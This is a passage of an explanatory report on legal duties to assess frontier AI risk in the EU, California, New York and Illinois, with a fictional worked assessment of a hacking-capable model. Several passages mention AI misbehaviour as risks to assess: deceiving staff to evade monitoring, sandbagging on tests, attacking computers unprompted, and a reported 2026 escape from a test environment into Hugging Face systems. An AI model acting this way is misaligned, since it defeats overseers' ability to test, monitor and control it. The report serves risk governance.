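# Mandatory AI risk assessment in the EU and the US: what the law requires and what it may require by 2030

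## What a legal duty to assess AI risk is

A legal duty to assess AI risk requires a company that makes or uses artificial intelligence (AI) to identify how its model or system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be, and decide in writing whether the risk is acceptable. As of December 2026, such duties are in force for frontier models, the most capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks, in the European Union under its AI Act and in California. New York and Illinois have enacted similar duties that take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's central requirements start a year later. No US federal statute imposes such a duty, though several bills before Congress would.

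Companies were assessing these risks before any law required it. In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The EU enacted the AI Act a month later. California's first attempt, SB 1047, met heavy opposition from industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53. Its text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by the public archive AGORA, opens with the legislature's finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks, which are written rules for assessing severe risks and responding to each level of risk, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and concluded that the heaviest US proposals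 had failed while the ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Much of what the state laws now require therefore comes from developers' own procedures, which the laws make enforceable.

### Assessment, evaluation, audit and reporting

"Safety testing" can refer to several different activities, and a law can require one without the others. One is *model evaluation*, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, before releasing a model that is highly capable in biology, a developer might give two groups of volunteers a laboratory planning exercise, let only one group use the model, and compare their scores.

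In a *risk assessment*, the assessor considers that result alongside matters that tests of the model cannot settle alone, such as who will have access to the model, how determined they might be and how many people an attack could kill. The assessor then judges in writing how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, neither of which an evaluation requires.

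A developer may publish its *safety framework* long before it assesses a particular model. The framework sets out, for instance, the score at which the developer will treat a model as dangerous and the protections it will then add. It covers all the developer's models and contains no findings about any of them. An *external audit* usually comes after the assessment. An outside firm checks the records to see whether the developer carried out the assessment it committed to in its framework and acted on the score. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with a lax framework could pass easily.

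*Incident reporting* applies after something has gone wrong. Suppose the released model, in ordinary use, deceives the developer's staff to evade their monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The limit in New York will be 72 hours under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that contains the final text of the state's law.

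The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* helps distinguish these duties because it deals with each separately. A large developer must publish a framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, disclose how far outside evaluators took part, hire an independent auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. The audit covers compliance with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. For outside testing, the developer only has to describe its approach and disclose how much testing took place. As the text stands, a company could apparently satisfy the audit requirement without any outsider testing its model. CSIS blurs this distinction when it describes third-party evaluation as independent experts testing a model and then counts Illinois among the states that make it compulsory.

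### When a duty is mandatory

Four questions sort mandatory duties from voluntary ones:

- Whom does the duty bind?
- What must they do?
- Who sees the result?
- What happens if they do not do it?

A duty to assess risk is mandatory when it binds a company whether or not the company has agreed to it, requires an assessment, lets someone outside the company see at least part of the result, and carries a legal consequence for failure. An arrangement that a company can decline, or leave without penalty, is voluntary however demanding its content. The condition about who sees the result needs the most judgement, because companies nearly always share only part of it, and only with some people. It also affects how well the other conditions work, because an authority that sees nothing will struggle to show that a company has failed.

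SB 53 meets the test, though more weakly on some questions than others. It binds every "large frontier developer", roughly a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

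SB 53 sets no method for the assessment and no level of acceptable risk. The company chooses a procedure in its framework, and the law requires the company to follow it. The law does not forbid releasing a model after a worrying assessment unless the company's own framework does. An earlier version of New York's bill, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared with the Californian law, would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The legislature later replaced that version with a text much closer to California's, without the ban.

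People outside the company normally receive only summaries of the assessments. Anyone can read the developer's framework and, with each new or substantially modified model, a summary of the assessments and their findings. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It also sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

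If a large developer fails to publish a compliant document or breaks its own framework, only California's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this class. The duty is clearly mandatory, but it is much less clear whether a penalty of that size would change a large company's decision about a valuable model.

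The federal government's arrangement for testing models before release is voluntary, so it does not create a legal duty to assess risk. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that, according to CSIS, created only a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their models before release. Around the same time the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in the autumn), made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that chooses not to join these arrangements breaks no law. For those that do join, the government mostly evaluates the models itself, which leaves open whether the developer has to weigh the risk and reach a decision. The White House accord, a safety agreement that six AI companies signed with the President on 29 September 2026, is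 also voluntary.

Some measures have legal force but don't meet the test because they don't require an assessment. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A company could obey that order without assessing anything. Connecticut's new protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers don't require an assessment either. They use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), but they require companies to refrain from retaliation and set up anonymous reporting channels.

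### The legal instruments

The AI Act is an EU *regulation*, a law that applies directly in every member state without separate national legislation. Its central duty on frontier models requires providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the market, to assess and mitigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act does not set out a step-by-step procedure for doing this.

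Two kinds of voluntary document supply the detail. A *code of practice* sets out one way of meeting the law's requirements. A provider that signs the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 and follows it can use it to show compliance. A provider that refuses to sign has the same duties under the AI Act but has to show compliance another way. A *harmonised standard* is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. This gives the company firmer protection than the Code does, and under the Act providers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is available.

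In the United States, the strongest of these instruments is the *statute*, a law that a legislature passes and a president or governor usually signs. A state statute can apply to companies based outside the state. New York's covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York.

An *agency rule* also has the force of law, but an agency can make one only within the powers that a statute gives it. Those powers can be narrow. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that let developers meet a suitable federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, but no agency may change the definition of a frontier model. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition each year, and only the legislature can enact it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts let the Attorney General rewrite such definitions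 by rule, but legislators removed that power.

An *executive order* is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, and Congress had not passed a law that would have kept the requirement in force.

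A *voluntary agreement* depends on the consent of those who sign it. They can often conclude it quickly, and it can cover matters on which no legislature has a majority for a law. But unless the agreement includes enforceable terms, a company that stops cooperating faces little risk in court.

### The regimes in December 2026

The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed those duties to December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to August 2028 for those in regulated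 products.

California's statute took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It is often listed as already in force because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the Attorney General had set up an enforcement unit and that registration for large developers had opened.

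In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law. Its registration requirement takes effect in 2027, and its framework and audit requirements follow in 2028. Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills in June, but in October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as states with enacted frontier laws.

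| Regime | Whom it binds | What they must assess | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, and some of the organisations that use the systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products | Mainly national authorities |
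| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees registration and reports |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use, with a yearly external audit of compliance | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit | Attorney General |
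| US federal government | No company by statute; only those that volunteer | No statutory assessment; government evaluation of models before release | Voluntary framework since June 2026 | None |

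## Which developers and models the laws cover

A developer can determine whether these laws cover it by asking, in order, whether its model is general-purpose, how much computation went into training it, who counts as the provider, where the model is offered, and how much revenue the company has. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one used in California and New York, and revenue affects a company's duties only in those two states.

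### The type of model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. No measurement settles whether a model fits that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or can produce images or video from a written prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

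The compute threshold has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech does not meet the definition even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and an unusually versatile model meets it even if its training compute was below the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

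The two states use the term "foundation model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text of New York's law, both define it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Frontier chatbots clearly meet this definition, but large specialised models may not. A model that only forecasts the weather, for example, would fall outside all three laws, however much compute its developer used.

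### The amount of training compute

In the EU, developers of most general-purpose models have only documentation and copyright duties. They must also assess systemic risk if a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026). The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

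For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the European Commission gives a simple approximation:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how the parameters should change. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. At half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to just over 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

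The Commission's general rule is that developers must count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the generation of publicly available synthetic data. The Commission allows the estimate to be wrong by up to 30 per cent, provided the developer documents its assumptions.

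The state laws are much less detailed. They count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but they have no rule on synthetic data and state no margin of error. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the Commission's method, but the text of SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the model exceeds California's threshold.

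### Notification, contest and designation in the EU

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. Notification can therefore come well before there is a finished model to test. The provider reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached the number.

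When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The obvious way is to use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider has the burden of proof. But the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a model just over the threshold should be easier to exempt as the most advanced models improve. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing a systemic risk and does not exempt a model for having them. The duties end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments.

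The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but it needs new reasons. If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company, and the provider's duties date from the moment the model qualified.

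### The provider and the market

Under EU law, a model's provider is the company that places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based and even if it had someone else develop the model or offers it for free. If a company uploads its model to a public repository, the company is the provider, not the repository. Offering a model for download, through a programming interface (API), or inside a chatbot or mobile app counts as placing it on the market. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the models have systemic risk.

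A company can also come under the Act without offering the model to anyone. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that in-house models are outside the Act. The Act does exempt some research and development before release, and the extent of that exemption has become important in enforcement.

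If a developer supplies its model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the developer is normally the provider. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the product's maker becomes the provider instead and could therefore take on duties for a model it did not train.

New York's law requires some connection with the state and exempts academic research at the state's universities. SB 53 has no clause on territory. Neither law's definition of a frontier developer covers most businesses that use AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

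### Company size

The AI Act has no revenue threshold for these duties. Under the state laws, any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. The heavier duties, including the safety framework and the assessment of catastrophic risk, apply only if the company and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies and companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation would count as large.

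A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could release a model above 10^26 operations without any duty under these laws to assess catastrophic risk, at least until the year after its revenue passed the threshold. A test based on spending would be harder for such a company to avoid. The original version of New York's law covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature dropped the cost test when it adopted California's definition.

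### Companies that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of so large a change. It acknowledges that few modifications are this large now.

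Consider a model with 400 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is above the EU threshold and below the state threshold. One third of that compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the laws apply if another company fine-tunes the model.

| Compute for fine-tuning | Share of original compute | Does the modifier become a provider in the EU? | Total compute | Is the total over the state line? |
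|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 × 10^25 | 28% | No | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 42% | Yes | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

The middle row holds only if the modifier knows or can estimate how much compute the original model took. If it can't, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then make the company a provider. Developers often keep parameter and token counts secret, so a modifier could easily be unable to estimate the original compute.

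The US entry in the last row is uncertain because neither statute settles whether the modifier is a frontier developer. Both define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The modified model exceeds that total, but the modifier itself used only 3 × 10^25. However, both laws count the original training run as well as the modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the earlier compute might count toward the modifier's total.

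If the original developer did the fine-tuning itself, it would clearly become a frontier developer in both states, although the total of 1.02 × 10^26 is only 2 per cent over the states' threshold, well within the error of most estimates. Nothing would change in the EU, because the developer would already be the provider and the Commission treats its later versions as the same model.

### How many models and companies

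By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Huawei. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was more speculative.

Both numbers are now too low. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the state threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. A reasonable estimate as of December 2026 is several dozen models over the EU threshold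 and around 30 over the state threshold.

There are far fewer companies than models, since each company tends to train several. Epoch AI's mid-2025 review listed seven with enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Anthropic makes eight, so there are probably close to ten large frontier developers. At least a dozen companies have trained models over the EU threshold. Not all of their models are subject to the EU duties today, because some may not be on the EU market and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

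### Whether to keep compute thresholds

Training compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is, partly because of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the Commission's method doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, according to the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, but the amended text has no such clause.

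Thresholds also leave out the compute that a model uses when it runs. A model that reasons at length before answering, or works as one of many agents, can do more without further training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so some dangerous models may fall below a fixed compute threshold. At the same time, rising investment pushes more models above it, including many no longer near the frontier. In Epoch AI's median projection, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030; its low and high scenarios give 61 and 528. A regulator would have to supervise them all or raise the threshold.

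Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also leave more small, efficient models outside the rules.

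The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. Capability tests require an existing model, and their results depend partly on how hard the tester tries to draw out its abilities. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, which the developer can easily calculate from its own records.

Outsiders have more trouble estimating training compute. When Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores for models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. An authority that wants to check a company's figure therefore needs access to the company's records.

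Capability benchmarks are the main alternative to a compute threshold, and the AI Act already provides for them. Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with indicators of capability. Using compute as a first filter and capabilities to correct its mistakes seems better than relying on either alone. The EU can do this because the Commission can exempt a weak model above the threshold and designate a strong one below it.

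California and New York have no such power, so a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations stays outside their laws however capable it is. In its SB 53 findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must make recommendations on the law's definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

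## How to assess systemic risk under the EU AI Act

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, usually because its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, its provider has four duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. In the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
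- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The wording of Article 55 has not changed since the EU adopted the Act, according to Holistic AI's *Article 55*, which the compliance company checked against the official consolidated text. The article does not specify particular tests or risks, an acceptable level of risk, or a number of days for reporting an incident.

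The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) supplies most of that detail. Its ten commitments form a procedure that runs from the start of training until the company retires the model.

Suppose a company called Fellside has signed the Code and is training a model called Tarn, which will write and run software for its customers. The company, the model and all figures about them are fictional. On 11 January 2027, Fellside works out that Tarn's training will pass the threshold. It plans to release the model on 1 June.

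| Step | When it falls due | Fellside's deadline for Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | 25 January 2027 |
| Approve the safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release | 22 February 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of approval | 1 March 2027 |
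| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release | Before 1 June 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By release | 1 June 2027 |
| Update the model report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, and sooner if the reasoning in the report no longer holds | 1 December 2027 |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months from release, and sooner if it may have become inadequate | 1 June 2028 |

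### Writing the safety framework

The most important part of the framework is a set of *systemic risk tiers*, levels of capability at which the company will treat a risk as more serious. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company describes the protections it would need at each tier and forecasts when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. It must also justify why it thinks these criteria keep the risk acceptable.

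The framework sets points during training, such as a given amount of compute, at which the company will run quick automated tests. It also assigns responsibility for risk. A company can presume it has done this properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

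For cyber offence, Fellside bases its tiers on 50 simulated computer networks with defences typical of a hospital or a regional water company. To succeed, a model has to break into a network and take over its main server without human help.

| Tier | Share of networks the model takes over | What Fellside commits to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Train the model to refuse attack requests and monitor its use |
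| 2 | 20% to under 50% | Add filters on requests and answers; release only if the model would cause fewer than 0.5 additional serious attacks a year |
| 3 | 50% or more | No general release; access only for vetted security teams |

As a safety margin, Fellside will raise every measured score by ten percentage points and double every estimate of the number of attacks before comparing them with these limits. Its earlier models each took over fewer than 10 per cent of the networks, so they are in Tier 1 even with the margin. Fellside forecasts that Tarn will reach Tier 2.

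The Code does not set these numbers. Fellside could have started Tier 3 at 80 per cent, or accepted two additional attacks a year, provided it gave reasons. The AI Office sees those reasons unredacted and can challenge them, but it has no official figure to compare Fellside's numbers with.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must consider four risks, whatever its model is for:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
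- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company then looks for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. Such a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Fellside, for instance, considers the risk of fake intimate images and drops it because Tarn cannot produce images. It could not drop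 any of the four compulsory risks, although it might find that one of them is very low.

For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios in which harm might occur. Fellside writes three for cyber offence. In the first, a moderately skilled criminal group uses Tarn to break into hospitals and demand ransoms. In the second, a state-backed group uses Tarn to find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. In the third, Tarn attacks an outside computer without being instructed to while carrying out a task.

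An incident since the experts drafted the Code has made the third scenario more plausible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in-house for their hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Signatories must take account of serious incidents that involve similar models, so Fellside would have trouble justifying an assessment that left this scenario out.

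### Modelling how harm would occur

*Risk modelling* breaks a scenario into the steps that lead to harm. In the hospital scenario, a criminal group decides to use Tarn, gets past its safeguards, breaks into a hospital's network and disables enough systems to disrupt care. Listing these steps shows Fellside what it needs to find out. It can test whether people get past the safeguards and whether the model can break into networks, but testing the model won't show how many groups would attempt such an attack.

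For that, the company needs what the Code calls model-independent information. It can search incident databases, review the literature, interview experts or forecast trends. Fellside estimates from police reports and interviews that 200 criminal groups have the skill and motive to attempt such an attack, and that 10 per cent of them would try to use Tarn in a given year. The 10 per cent figure is close to a guess, and Fellside has to record it as an assumption.

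### Evaluating the model

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond providers' existing best practice. Results must be accurate in the test setting, hold up outside it and be reproducible. The company must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks can miss unexpected abilities.

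A low score could mean that a model is weak or that the tester did not try hard enough. Testers therefore have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the company's scenarios could, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or further training. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for instance that it recognises a test and deliberately does badly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

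Fellside's team tests a version of Tarn that does not refuse requests, and the model takes over 12 of the 50 networks, or 24 per cent. An outside firm then gives Tarn better hacking tools and three times as long for each network, and Tarn takes over 17, or 34 per cent. Fellside has to use the higher figure, since criminals could buy the same tools. Adding the ten-point margin brings the score to 44 per cent, which puts Tarn in Tier 2.

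A careful reviewer would probably question that margin. With only 50 networks, a score of 34 per cent is statistically compatible with a true success rate between about 22 and 48 per cent. A ten-point margin is too small to cover that range, and under the Code it should also allow for improvements in the model after the assessment and for safeguards that fail. Fellside could respond by testing more networks or widening the margin.

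The company must also evaluate its safeguards if its decision depends on them. The outside firm sends 200 disguised requests for help with an attack to the protected version of Tarn, and 80 of them get past the safeguards.

### When outside evaluators are required

The signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or managerially. They also need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security.

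A company has two possible excuses for not using outside evaluators. One is that it looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Fellside would therefore have a reason to use a margin wider than ten points.

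The other excuse is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model and know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Fellside can't use this excuse for Tarn because Tarn is much better at hacking than Fellside's earlier models. Fellside could probably use it later for a smaller, cheaper version of Tarn.

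The reference model will usually have gone through the full assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve, even if it was never assessed under the Code. The company must have detailed knowledge of that model and no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This exception probably matters less each year, because few new frontier models will score as low as one from early 2025.

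### Estimating the risk and deciding whether to proceed

A company can express its estimate of probability and severity in numbers or in words. A word such as "moderate" is enough if the method behind it is at least state-of-the-art. Fellside uses numbers. It multiplies the number of criminal groups by the share that would try to use Tarn, the share of those that would get past its safeguards, and the share of those that would seriously disrupt a hospital. It puts the last share at 20 per cent, below Tarn's test score, because real networks have people defending them.

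200 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 1.6 additional serious attacks a year

Doubling this for the safety margin gives 3.2, far above the limit of 0.5. The risk is not acceptable, so Fellside cannot release Tarn yet. Under the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment, starting from risk identification.

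Fellside decides that only customers whose identity it has checked may let Tarn operate on computer networks unsupervised, and it starts looking for attacks that users split across several conversations. When it repeats the assessment, it adds a scenario in which criminals steal a verified customer's account. The outside firm tries another 200 disguised requests, including some from a supposedly stolen account, and ten get through.

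200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.2 additional serious attacks a year

The doubled estimate is 0.4, so the cyber offence risk does not stop Fellside from proceeding. Fellside can proceed only if it also finds each of the other systemic risks, and then the overall risk, acceptable.

This result depends heavily on the guess that 10 per cent of the groups would try to use Tarn. At 30 per cent, the estimate would triple to 0.6 attacks a year, above the limit even before the margin. If Fellside had simply called the risk "moderate", though, the AI Office could not see which assumption mattered most.

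The Code goes further than California's SB 53 because it prohibits signatories from releasing a model with unacceptable risks, while SB 53 lets developers decide this in their own frameworks. The difference may be smaller in practice, because signatories also decide which risks are acceptable.

The calculation also assumes that criminals can reach Tarn only through Fellside's service. If they stole Tarn's parameters, they could run the model without safeguards, and the estimate would rise to four attacks a year. Signatories therefore have to choose which attackers their security must withstand, and these must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone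 can download.

### Sending the AI Office a model report

The *model report* contains the company's detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, along with the conditions under which that justification would fail. In its report, Fellside might summarise the decision on cyber offence like this:

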